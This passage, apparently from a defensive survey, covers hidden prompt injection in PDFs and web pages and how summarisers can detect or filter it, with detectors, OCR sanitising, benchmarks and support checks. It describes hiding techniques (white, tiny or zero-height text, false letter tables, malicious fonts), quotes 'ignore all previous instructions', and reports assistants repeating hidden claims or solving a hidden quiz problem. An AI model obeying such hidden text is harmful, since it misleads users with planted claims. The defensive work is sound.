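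PhantomLint also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one. These were 89 PDFs, mostly CVs and preprints, and 24 web pages. It correctly ignored the visible instructions in six other documents.

The perfect score applies only to instructions with familiar wording. Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also the first phrase on the tool's own list. Another 17 were preprints that Lin had already found through a keyword search. The tool missed none of the 113 documents, so its true miss rate for instructions like these is probably below 3%.

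Hidden false statements are a larger gap. The false certification in Li's compliance report does not resemble an instruction, so the search in step 2 would normally miss it and OCR would never run. A developer could remove the search and run OCR on every block, but then any OCR error could cause a false alarm.

The search produces few false alarms because it ignores most of those errors. Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025 and got three alarms, all false, a rate of 0.092%. With so few alarms, the true rate for similar papers could be anywhere from about one in 5,300 to one in 370. Two of the alarms came from OCR errors on letters outside the English alphabet, and the third came from a passage deliberately set in very small type. A collection in many languages would probably produce more false alarms.

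Murray chose these papers because the conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them. Murray inspected only the three papers the tool flagged, so the test measures its false alarms but not its misses.

The tool sometimes reports only part of a hidden instruction. Murray still counted these cases as successful detections, because the reported words only had to overlap with the instruction. A sanitiser that deleted only the reported words might leave the rest for the model to read. It is safer to remove the whole block or hold the document for a person to check.

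PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for all the conference's papers. That is acceptable for screening submissions overnight but too slow for someone waiting for a summary.

### Checking the file's structure first

Liu and Ming built a scanner that reads the PDF's commands and font data instead of rendering the page. It flags structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible text. The scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering each paper and reading it with Tesseract took more than 20 seconds on the same computer.

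The scanner flags far more harmless files than PhantomLint does, although the rate depends on the type of structure:

| Structure flagged | 5,000 PDFs from the web | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text or false letter tables | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Incomplete font data | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The high rate of font findings in academic papers comes mostly from LaTeX, a typesetting system that often embeds fonts without the table that assigns letters to codes. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings, and all were harmless.

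The scanner detected all 25 of Liu and Ming's test cases, but they had written its rules for those cases. It flagged five of seven files from another research toolkit, missing text hidden in metadata and in zero-width characters. Liu and Ming recommend using it to sort incoming files, so that only flagged files go on to the slower OCR comparison with the rendered page. This saves most of the processing time, but a file that hides text only in ways the scanner doesn't know will never reach OCR.

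### What CrackedPDFs adds

A trained classifier could replace hand-written rules if it learns to recognise hidden instructions rather than incidental features of the training files. *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests whether classifiers do this. It contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents, and 9,774 of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction. The harmless files include matched controls made from the same base documents as the injected files. All versions of a document are placed together in either the training set or the test set, so a classifier can't succeed by remembering the document.

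The results use F1, a score that combines precision *P*, the share of flagged files that are injected, with recall *R*, the share of injected files that the detector flags:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

| Detector | F1 on 2,919 test files |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, on extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression, on PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, on PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid, on structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
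| Word-frequency model, on extracted text | 1.000 |

One third of the test files contain injections, so a program that flagged every file would score 0.5. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, did no better. PromptGuard, Meta's prompt-injection classifier, received only plain text and found a quarter of the injected files.

The word-frequency model's perfect score is the least useful result, because the model relied on artificial phrases, including a fixed marker that the benchmark's generator put around every hidden instruction. A real attacker would not include these phrases. Without an audit of which words the model used, a developer might have chosen it as the best detector.

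The hybrid model combines counts of features such as off-page, white and tiny text with the extracted text, after a cleaning step removes the known markers. It found 971 of the 973 injected test files and raised 78 false alarms among 1,946 harmless ones. The paper's separate accuracy figure for the matched controls implies that the model flagged about 8% of them, and that almost all of the false alarms were on these controls rather than on clean originals.

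The large gap between the hybrid model and the structure-only models suggests that much of the hybrid model's success comes from the wording. *CrackedPDFs* gives no score for the cleaned text alone, so it is unclear how much the structural evidence contributes. All the instructions came from one generator, so the text may contain regularities that the cleaning did not remove.

Tests on types of attack absent from the model's training data support this caution. For acrostics, which spell out a message with the first letters of words or lines, the model scored the injected file higher than its control in only 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. For another attack, which uses tiny glyphs, it scored the injected file higher in every pair but still did poorly at classifying files as injected or harmless, because its cut-off score did not suit that attack.

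The benchmark's files are all synthetic and one page long, and it doesn't cover scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector. PhantomLint isn't among its baselines, so the 0.960 and Murray's perfect detection rate can't be compared.

### Sending the model only what OCR reads

An application can skip detection by rendering every page, running OCR and giving the model only the resulting text. This removes text that does not show up in the image, including false statements, without a list of suspicious phrases. It also defeats false letter tables, ActualText and malicious fonts, because OCR reads the shapes on the page.

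Rendering helps only while the application renders every page. Gemini's web chat product was the one that treated short and long PDFs differently in Liu and Ming's tests. None of their 25 gaps worked on documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked when they put the attack on the last page of a 120-page document. Users received no sign of the change. Cost may explain why the product handled the longer document differently.

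OCR also passes on any instruction that is visible on the page. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted visible commands into 89 documents and gave the documents to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The model followed 71% of the commands when it read the original text, 42% when it read OCR text and 1% when it read page images. OCR errors don't seem to explain much of the drop from 71% to 42%, because correcting them within the commands raised the rate by only about three percentage points.

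Those commands told the model to add a marker to its answer or change the answer's format. When a command told Qwen to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase, Qwen obeyed in 78% of trials even when given page images. The five other models almost never did. Page images can therefore protect better than OCR text against visible commands, but how much better depends on the model and the command.

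*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that sounds similar but does not remove hidden text. Its program takes text already extracted by a parser and draws it in black on a white background. This lowered the rate at which each of the ten tested models followed injected commands, except where the rate was already zero and stayed there. But text that was white in the original file is also drawn in black, so the false certification would still reach the summary. To remove hidden text, the application has to render the original page.

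### What OCR gets wrong

OCR errors do more damage when OCR supplies all the text the model reads, because a mistake on any page can end up in the summary. PhantomLint uses OCR only on suspicious passages, where a mistake may cause a false alarm.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) measured such mistakes by testing 58 OCR and vision models on 1,475 pages. Each page came in a clean version, a digitally degraded one and one that had been photographed, photocopied or shared as a compressed screenshot. The score, out of 100, combines text, formulas and tables. The best model averaged 79.69 over the three versions, and the mean was 63.84. On clean pages, which are closest to a PDF rendered by software, the best model scored 87.16.

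Formulae were difficult, with a best average of 77.8. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula score of 98.50 on another benchmark, OmniDocBench, so results depend heavily on the choice of pages. The model OvisOCR2 scored 96.58 overall on OmniDocBench but 81.53 on the clean pages of the newer test. The newer pages may be harder, or the models may have seen pages like the older ones in training. A developer should measure errors on the documents that the application will process.

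**Small print** often contains conditions and limits that belong in a summary. *Youtu-Parsing* (2026) reports that its model passed 87.8% of tests on long passages of tiny text, so it failed about one in eight. Models can also omit ordinary text. On one clean page in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, a model left out a category and its 25% weight but kept the categories next to it, so a reader of the output would have no reason to suspect an omission.

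Scores vary most on **non-Latin scripts**. In *MORE* (2026), a benchmark of 149 languages, the best model scored 95.45 on Latin scripts, 84.72 on Arabic scripts and 71.94 on a group of Indic and related scripts. In *MDPBench* (2026), which covers 17 languages, open models did 14% worse on average on non-Latin scripts.

Newer models have narrowed this gap. On MDPBench, the model in *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) scored 88.8% on Latin scripts and 84.9% on others, and *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports a difference of 1.5 points, down from 23.7 for the previous version. These gains may not extend to the many smaller languages in MORE, and they don't apply to Tesseract, the older program that PhantomLint uses.

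Giving page images directly to a model avoids the separate OCR step, but the model can still misread the text. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on programming tasks with all outside text supplied as images. Two of them solved 9 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks, because a single wrong character can spoil a change to a program. An account number or a dose would be equally sensitive to such an error.

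A compromise is to keep the extracted text and use OCR only to decide which parts to pass on. If OCR finds nearly the same word at the same place on the page, the application keeps the extracted word, with its exact spelling and digits. If the place is blank, it drops the word. If the two words clearly differ, as with a malicious font, it flags the passage. Liu and Ming suggest comparing the extracted text with the displayed page as a long-term defence, but they did not test this. The application would still need time to render every page, and formulae would probably cause many false flags.

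### Faint text that software can read

OCR can be better than people at reading pale text. Murray found that Tesseract reads #fefefe letters on a white page, which are practically invisible at a contrast ratio of about 1.01. Because the words appear in the OCR text, a simple comparison with the file's text would not flag them as hidden. An application that sends only OCR text to its model would also pass them on.

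PhantomLint reduces the problem by blurring areas of low contrast before it runs OCR. Murray doesn't report how pale text has to be for the blur to remove it, or whether that threshold matches what people can see. On pages with a white background, turning every nearly white pixel white would be more predictable. An attacker could respond by using a slightly darker grey, as with the contrast limit for web pages.

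Fading the text can also make the attack less likely to work. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) placed instructions in pictures and found that text blended into the background was harder for people to notice but also harder for models to read. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with the most distinct text and 18% with the most blended. An attacker needs text that is too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for software to read, and better OCR widens that range.

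At a high resolution, OCR can read text so tiny that a person sees only a thin line, but at a low resolution it misses legitimate footnotes. A reasonable starting point is to render the page at roughly the size people read it. The sanitiser can also take the font size and colour from the PDF and flag text below a set size or contrast, even when OCR reads it correctly.

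## Choosing the text a summary is checked against

If the reference text for a support check still contains a hidden passage, a summary that repeats the passage will pass because the reference supports it. This mistake is easy to make because the application already has the extracted text it gave the model and can reuse it as the reference without extra work.

The alternative is to check the summary against the visible text, which an application can get from a browser's computed styles for a web page or from OCR of the rendered page for a PDF. The table shows what each reference text would reveal if the check made no mistakes of its own:

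| Hidden in the file | Effect on the summary | Checked against extracted text | Checked against visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | Repeats the fact | Missed | Caught |
| An instruction that states a claim to promote | Repeats the claim | Missed | Caught |
| An instruction to praise the document | Adds baseless praise | May be missed | Caught |
| An instruction to leave something out | Omits it | Missed | Missed |

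A check that looks for matching words could wrongly accept an instruction to praise a paper's novelty as evidence that the paper is novel. Checking against either reference text doesn't help with omissions or a change of tone, because every statement that remains can still be true. The pirate-style summary in Verma and Yadav's experiment would pass both checks because it correctly described a page of customer reviews full of jargon.

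Real hidden text can combine an instruction with a claim. The company RWA.io's report on bank deposits contained transparent text on its cover and page 9. The text included an instruction to highlight RWA.io in summaries and a claim that RWA.io was the leading platform in its field. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits*, Turrin uploaded the report to four assistants and asked for the field's leading source or recommended solution. SuperGrok, ChatGPT and Claude named RWA.io, although Claude also warned about the hidden instructions. Gemini named something else.

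Turrin worded the question to match the hidden text and did not try a clean copy of the report. An assistant might name a report's publisher even without the hidden text, so the answers alone don't prove that the text worked. The choice of reference still matters, because a check against the extracted text would find the claim about RWA.io almost word for word. The company's chief executive said the company had not known about the text, so even a reputable publisher's file may contain hidden text.

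In their tests of commercial services, Liu and Ming also ran the same documents without the PDF tricks, a control that Turrin's tests lacked. The false claims and answers never appeared in these 1,260 runs. The models were therefore reporting text that the services had extracted, not inventing it, so a check against that text would not have flagged the false statements.

### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

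In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) shows that hidden text can mislead an assistant without making anything the assistant writes false. Howard's team made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, each with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version also contained hidden text, including a sixth problem (solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0), a question about the solver's provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*.

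The team gave each version to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the clean version. In the other version, they also solved the sixth problem correctly, finding the solutions 3 and 8. They did not carry out the signing request, repeat the film line or visibly answer the question about their identity.

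Both assistants noted that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, yet included it. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes for AI as "document content, not instructions". That rule helps against a request to sign something, but not against an extra problem, which looks like ordinary document content.

The sixth answer would pass a check against the extracted text, because the problem is in that text and the solution is right. It would fail a check against the visible text, provided the check covers whether the document contains the problem. A check of the algebra alone would pass it with either text. Similarly, a hidden paragraph of true but irrelevant facts can change what a summary is about, and checking the summary against outside sources would find nothing wrong.

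Howard recorded only one run per assistant for each version, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens. The assistants' notes would have alerted a careful reader, but an application that copies only the answers into another document would omit the notes.

### Summarising twice

An application can also write a second summary from the visible text and compare it with the one made from the extracted text. If hidden text influenced the first summary, the two should differ. In principle, the comparison can reveal omissions and changes of tone, which a support check misses. However, two summaries of the same document differ even when hidden text has no influence.

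Verma and Yadav compared summaries in this way, but used clean and injected versions of each page instead of visible and extracted text. They measured similarity by counting matching words and by comparing meaning. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) calls these kinds of measure lexical overlap and semantic overlap.

**ROUGE-L** measures lexical overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though other words may come in between. *StatLLM* (2025), which uses it to compare computer code, divides the length of this sequence, *LCS*, by the length of each text and combines the two results:

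*R = LCS / length of text A*

*P = LCS / length of text B*

*ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)*

"The company has a SOC 2 certification" and "The company has no SOC 2 certification" contradict each other but score 0.86, because they share six of their seven words in order. The first sentence scores only 0.14 against "An auditor certified the firm's security controls", which means nearly the same thing, because the only word they share is "the".

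**Embedding similarity** tries to avoid this problem. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

*similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

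In Verma and Yadav's study, the average ROUGE-L between clean and injected summaries was 0.30 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.33 for Gemma, and the embedding similarity was about 0.70 for both. Most of the injections had failed, even though these scores look like evidence of heavy manipulation.

The successful injections can't explain the low averages. Even if Gemma's 22 manipulated summaries had all scored zero against the clean ones, the other 118 pairs would average only 0.39 on ROUGE-L and about 0.82 on embedding similarity. The true averages for those pairs are probably lower, because even a pirate-style summary shares some words with the original. An alarm for ROUGE-L scores below 0.5 would therefore have gone off for most pages where the injection failed.

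Verma and Yadav did not summarise the same clean page twice, which would have shown how much of the difference was ordinary variation. The pages may also have increased that variation, since at least one consisted of meaningless business jargon that a model could summarise in many ways.

### How much summaries vary by chance

Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, supply the missing measurement for other models. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, a process called sampling, so the same prompt can produce different summaries. The researchers had three small models summarise one news article 100 times each with a fixed prompt and default settings, then compared every pair of summaries from the same model:

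| Model | Average embedding similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.66 | 0.16 |

Two of Llama's summaries of the same clean article could easily score 0.50, one standard deviation below its average. Verma and Yadav's 0.70 is within the range that chance alone can produce. However, the two studies used different models and documents, so they aren't directly comparable, and larger models may vary less.

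Scoring each summary against the source and comparing the two scores has the same problem. Bhatnagar and colleagues also used AlignScore, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a summary agrees with its source. Among Gemma's 100 summaries of that article, the highest and lowest scores were 0.99 apart.

A developer can turn off sampling so that the model always picks the most likely word, but the extracted and visible texts would still differ in line breaks, reading order and OCR errors. The researchers cite earlier studies in which typing errors noticeably changed a model's responses.

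*Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) had models summarise books from memory, five times each. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, hardly changed between repetitions, while a simple count of shared words varied by up to about 50%. But the paper warns that semantic scores like BERTScore can miss important changes of detail, and an attack through hidden text may change only a detail of the summary, such as a price.

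Even without noise, one false sentence barely affects a score for the whole text. If two summaries share the same 100 words and one adds a false 12-word sentence, ROUGE-L is still 0.94. Ordinary variation changes the score many times more than the false sentence does.

Generating several summaries from each text would make the comparison fairer. The application could measure how similar summaries from the same text are to each other, and raise an alert only if summaries from different texts are clearly less similar. Five from each text would mean ten summaries per document, and the check might still miss a single false sentence.

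### What tests on agents found

The closest published tests of running a model twice concern agents that use tools to take actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a neutral prompt instead. If both runs produce similar tool calls, the calls probably came from an instruction in the retrieved material, since only one run included the user's request.

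The strongest attack Zhu and colleagues tried succeeded against GPT-4o in 51% of cases with no defence. Comparing the tool calls from the two runs reduced this to 0.95%, but comparing the agent's complete output, including its text, reduced it only to 17.33%. They had turned sampling off, so deliberate randomness doesn't explain the difference. They attribute it to the text, which can differ between the two runs even when the malicious tool call is the same.

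Differences in wording hide attacks from MELON, which treats a match as the sign of an attack, but they cause false alarms when two summaries are compared, because there the sign is a mismatch. Free text is much harder to compare than tool calls, which have a fixed structure. Raising the similarity threshold for tool calls from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed MELON's results.

MELON would be a poor defence for a summariser. It checks only tool calls. Of 66 attacks it missed across three models, 73% worked through the agent's written response, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. The neutral prompt MELON uses for its second run also asks for a summary of the content. If the user has asked for a summary too, the two runs have nearly the same task, so similar output doesn't indicate an attack. The second run also roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

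*AgentSentry* (2026) comes closer to comparing summaries of cleaned and original text. It replays a step of an agent's work under four conditions, which pair either the original user request or a masked one with either the original material the agent received or a sanitised version. Changing only the material isolates the effect of whatever the sanitiser removed. But the replays produce candidate actions, and a method that works on those may not work on summaries.

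A more basic objection to summarising twice is that an application with a good visible text can deliver the summary made from it. The other summary is useful mainly when an investigator wants to know whether hidden text would have changed the result, or when OCR is too unreliable to supply the text for the final summary.

### Checking one summary against both texts

*CrackedPDFs* describes hidden prompt injection as a relationship between different views of a document, which a single text can't fully express. A support check can use both views without a second summary. The application checks each statement in the one summary against the visible text and again against the extracted text:

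| Visible text supports it | Extracted text supports it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An ordinary statement |
| No | Yes | The statement came from hidden content, or OCR made an error |
| No | No | The model invented it or followed an instruction |
| Yes | No | The parser dropped or changed the passage |

Both checks use the same summary, so random variation in wording can't make their results differ. The method also identifies the statement that needs attention, while a similarity score only indicates that something has changed. The method's accuracy still depends on how well the check determines whether the text supports each statement.

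Comparing the two results also helps with harmless hidden content. A user may want a presentation's speaker notes included in the summary, but a check against the visible text alone would flag every statement based on them. The application can add the notes to the reference text in a separate, labelled section and tell the reader which statements rely on them.

An OCR error that affects only the reference text can't put a wrong figure into the summary. At worst, the check flags a correct statement, which a person can check against the page.

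### What is left for the check after good cleaning

If sanitisation removes all the hidden text, the output check has fewer errors to catch. It can still catch statements the model invented, and some it added because of an instruction printed openly on the page. It can also catch mistakes in the cleaning, but only if its reference text doesn't come from that same cleaning step.

Suppose a web page advertises 20% off all orders, and a pale footer restricts the offer to new customers. A sanitiser with too strict a contrast limit deletes the footer, and the summary reports a discount for everyone. Checking the summary against the cleaned text won't reveal the error, because the footer is missing there too. A reference text taken from an image of the page contains the footer, so checking against it could reveal the conflict.

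The same dependence affects hidden text that cleaning misses. The share of hidden false statements that gets past both defences is the share cleaning misses times the share of those the check also misses. If cleaning misses 5% and a check against an independent reference misses 10% of those, 0.5% get through. If the check uses the cleaned text instead, it misses practically all of them, and the total stays at about 5%.

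A reference extracted with a second parser can still contain the same hidden text as the model's input. Liu and Ming tried seven PDF loaders from LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM applications, on a file that displayed the code LARK-27, followed by the characters XQ9, which were invisible because they were squashed to zero height. Four loaders based on different parsers returned LARK-27XQ9. A developer who used PyPDF for the model's input and PDFMiner for the reference would have the same wrong code in both. Only OpenDataLoader returned the code as displayed, but it lets other kinds of hidden text through. Some products with different names also share a parser. Liu and Ming left out an eighth loader because it was built on PDFMiner.

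An application that uploads PDFs to an outside service usually can't access the extracted text. Its own parser can only approximate what the model received, and that approximation can become outdated without notice. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps through OpenAI's own interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure, and the later GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to 18. These differences don't affect a reference based on the visible page, because the page looks the same whichever parser the service uses.

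Rendering every page for the check can be slow, but a summary draws on only part of a long document. For each statement in the summary, the application could find the supporting passage in the extracted text, then render that part of the page and use OCR to confirm that the passage is visible to a person. This would also cover hidden false facts, which PhantomLint's search for suspicious wording does not. The application would need the text that the model received, and the check would miss a visible correction elsewhere in the document.

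## Scoring whether the source supports each statement in a summary

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks programs that perform support checks, defines the task as deciding whether a given passage logically supports a given statement. The check doesn't consider whether the statement is true in the world, so if a company prints a lie openly in its report, a summary that repeats the lie should pass.

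The methods range from searching for a phone number to having a second language model read the evidence. All of them should check the summary against the visible text.

### Matching names, numbers, links and quotations

Links, phone numbers, account numbers, quotations, figures and names in a summary should appear almost letter for letter in the source, so a program can search the reference text for each one. In the Gmail demonstration of July 2025, Gemini's summary included a support number that the recipient could not see in the email. The program would not have found that number in the reference text, and the application could have removed it from the summary without interpreting the message.

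Links, phone numbers and quotations suit this method best, because there is no reason to reword them in a summary. The program should ignore spaces and punctuation in phone numbers. It should compare links by the address they lead to, since the displayed text can be anything.

Comparing numbers can cause false alarms, because a summary may correctly write "$1.2 million" for 1,200,000, or add two numbers that the source gives separately. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that compares the numbers in a statement with those in its source. In a test on 29,320 statements, this rule rejected 107 that people had labelled as supported and caught only 29 unsupported ones. The rule ran after the checker's other stages, which had probably caught the more obvious wrong numbers. A mismatched number is still a good reason to check a sentence more closely, though not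 to delete it automatically.

*Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a study of Indian court judgments, calculates the share of names in a summary that also occur in the judgment. This finds invented names, but a summary that swaps the two parties to a lawsuit still gets a perfect score. *CHI* (2026) therefore scores names, relations and quantities separately. It also does this because three wrong names can produce the same single score as three wrong numbers, even though they need different corrections.

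### Scoring each sentence with an entailment model

A passage entails a statement if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the statement. An entailment model is trained on pairs of texts to estimate how likely this is, so it can recognise support even when the wording differs. A typical check has five steps:

1. **Split** the summary into sentences.
2. **Find** the passages of the reference text closest in meaning to each sentence.
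3. **Score** the sentence against each of these passages, from 0 to 1.
4. **Keep** the sentence's best score.
5. **Combine** the sentence scores into a result for the summary.

If *E(p, s)* is the model's score for passage *p* and summary sentence *s*, the score of sentence *j* is:

*score(sⱼ) = max over i of E(pᵢ, sⱼ)*

The maximum is there because one supporting passage is enough, and most of a document has nothing to do with any given sentence. For a summary of *m* sentences, the two usual ways to combine the scores are:

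*mean = (score(s₁) + … + score(sₘ)) / m*

*minimum = the lowest of score(s₁), …, score(sₘ)*

Suppose the summary of Li's compliance report has five sentences. Four describe the visible report and score 0.95. The fifth repeats the hidden certification and scores 0.10. The mean is (4 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.78, which looks healthy, while the minimum is 0.10. A longer summary hides the planted sentence even better:

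| Way of combining | 5 sentences, 1 planted | 20 sentences, 1 planted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Share of sentences above 0.5 | 80% | 95% |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*Faithful by Design* (2026) scored 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, using the mean score and the share of scores above 0.5. Those measures are reasonable for comparing the overall quality of models' summaries, but someone looking for one planted sentence needs the lowest score.

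When a summary's score is the lowest of its sentence scores, wrongly flagging one sentence is enough to fail the whole summary. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 23% of fully supported five-sentence summaries and 64% of those with 20 sentences. Marking the sentence that failed is more useful than rejecting the summary.

Keeping only the highest support score for each sentence can also miss contradictions elsewhere in the source. In the earlier example of a discount that a footer limits to new customers, the sentence "All customers get 20% off" scores well against the main offer, and the footer doesn't lower that score. Many entailment models also estimate how strongly a passage contradicts a sentence, and *Faithful by Design* recorded this as well. A check that keeps both the highest support score and the highest contradiction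 score could catch the conflict, provided the footer is among the passages it compares.

The amount of source text in each passage also affects the score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, scored summaries of European court judgments with several checkers. AlignScore gave an average of 0.36 when they compared each summary sentence with single source sentences. The average for the same summaries rose to 0.64 when they added two neighbouring source sentences on each side.

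Cut-off scores don't transfer between checkers either. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026), one model's summaries scored 80 out of 100 on one checker, 87 on a second and 97 on a third. A developer has to set the cut-off separately for each checker and passage length, using real summaries.

### A language model as judge

A general language model can replace the entailment model. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) prompts a model to rate how well the source supports a summary, from 1 to 5. Like a mean, a single rating can be high even when one sentence is false, because the source still supports most of the summary.

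Checking one statement at a time helps. Hobbs and Hinson's checker correctly judged 15 summaries of news articles that one of its component models misjudged when it read each summary as a whole. In eight of these, checking the sentences separately had isolated a single wrong detail.

The judge should be able to answer that the text supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave human annotators these choices and added a fourth for supplementary remarks, which they counted as faithful. The judge would usually label a hidden certification as not mentioned and an altered price as contradicted. It should also copy out the passage it relied on, so that a plain text search can check that the passage was not invented.

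Chen and colleagues found that a plain judge of this kind did about as well as specialised detectors when models answered questions from supplied documents, some of them very long. However, calling a model for every statement is expensive. Hobbs and Hinson reduce the expense by having two fast models check every statement and calling a slower one unless both are confident that the source supports it. In their test, the fast pair decided 20% of the statements without the slower model, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct.

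### Making the summariser cite its evidence

The summarising model can help with this check by citing the passages it uses. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* tests a mode in which every sentence of an answer must cite a passage, and the system regenerates any sentence that doesn't. This rule is easy to enforce because a program only has to look for citation marks.

A summary can cite a passage that doesn't support its statement. The benchmark's results include paraphrases that went further than the passages they cited. If a trial report states that a drug reduced pain in some patients, a summary might claim that the drug relieves pain and cite that line. A model that works from extracted text can also cite a hidden passage and still satisfy the citation rule.

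The application has to look up each cited passage in the visible text, then use an entailment model or a judge to check whether the passage supports the statement. This takes less computation than searching the whole document, because the citation identifies the passage to compare. If the cited passage is in the file but not in the visible text, the application has also found hidden text.

### Is the output a summary at all?

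Some attacks make the model abandon its task, and a much simpler question can catch them. *Gandalf* is an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. In one version, the model has been told to summarise whatever text the player submits, which imitates an instruction hidden in a document. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, describe a level of this version where a second model call checks the output and gives one of three verdicts:

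- **"not a summary"** if the output does something else, such as telling a joke the text asked for
- **"reveals password"** if a reader could work out the password from the output
- **"ok"** otherwise

The examples in the checker's prompt distinguish reporting a request from carrying it out, a distinction any summariser needs. If the submitted text contains a request for the password, the output "The text asks about the password" is a correct summary and passes.

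The game ran in this form in October and November 2024 with three OpenAI models. Players met the checker and the other middle levels in random order, so their results are comparable. These are the shares of players who failed to get the password in the summarising version:

| Model | Checker, with a short system prompt | Longer system prompt, no checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 92% |
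| GPT-4 | 82% | 99% |

Pfister and colleagues call the checker unexpectedly weak. They attribute this to the checker using the same model as the summariser, which makes both vulnerable to the same attacks, and to it performing poorly on attacks unlike its examples. They also put more work into the long prompt than into the checker, so the table doesn't prove that prompts work better than checkers in general. They measured false alarms only for the open-ended chatbot version of the game, so it's unknown how often the summary checker would reject a good summary.

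Outside the game, the question is useful as a quick first filter for catching a model that answers with a joke or a single fixed phrase. It would miss the hidden certification, because a summary with one false sentence is still a summary. The fake Gmail warning might also get through, since Gemini attached it to an otherwise ordinary summary. An application could reduce that risk by asking the question about each paragraph separately.

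### How accurate current checkers are

Three older checkers still appear in much of the literature. SummaC (2022) applied entailment models to pairs of sentences. AlignScore (2023) learned a single scoring function from 4.7 million examples. MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at checking statements against a source. Researchers were still using AlignScore and MiniCheck to grade summaries in August 2026, but newer systems have overtaken them on LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark. This benchmark combines 11 collections of statements that people have labelled as supported or unsupported.

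The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of two rates:

*balanced accuracy = (share of supported statements accepted + share of unsupported statements caught) / 2*

Guessing scores 50%, however many of the statements are supported.

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model as judge | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Small trained checker | 77.4% |
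| ThinknCheck-1B | Smaller checker that reasons before answering | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |

Decision models, which several companies released in 2026, answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. They held the top five published places on the leaderboard in November 2026. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, scores higher than the best of these models, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

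The average gain over MiniCheck is a modest two points, but the differences are larger on some datasets. On the scientific claims in SciFact, MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, while the checker in *ThinknCheck* (2026) scored 64.7%. The same paper describes a failed variant, trained by rewarding correct answers, that tended to approve any statement that reused the document's phrasing, so a false sentence made of the source's own words would easily fool it.

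For summaries, the useful figures are the false alarm rate and the share of unsupported statements caught. Hobbs and Hinson give both for their own system and for a commercial decision model used alone:

| Summaries of | GauntletScore: false alarms | GauntletScore: caught | Single model: false alarms | Single model: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, several sentences | 5.0% | 57.9% | 2.6% | 36.8% |
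| News, one sentence | 35.1% | 85.0% | 23.5% | 75.1% |
| Interviews | 8.7% | 58.1% | 2.3% | 47.1% |
| Meetings | 11.9% | 72.7% | 2.7% | 64.7% |

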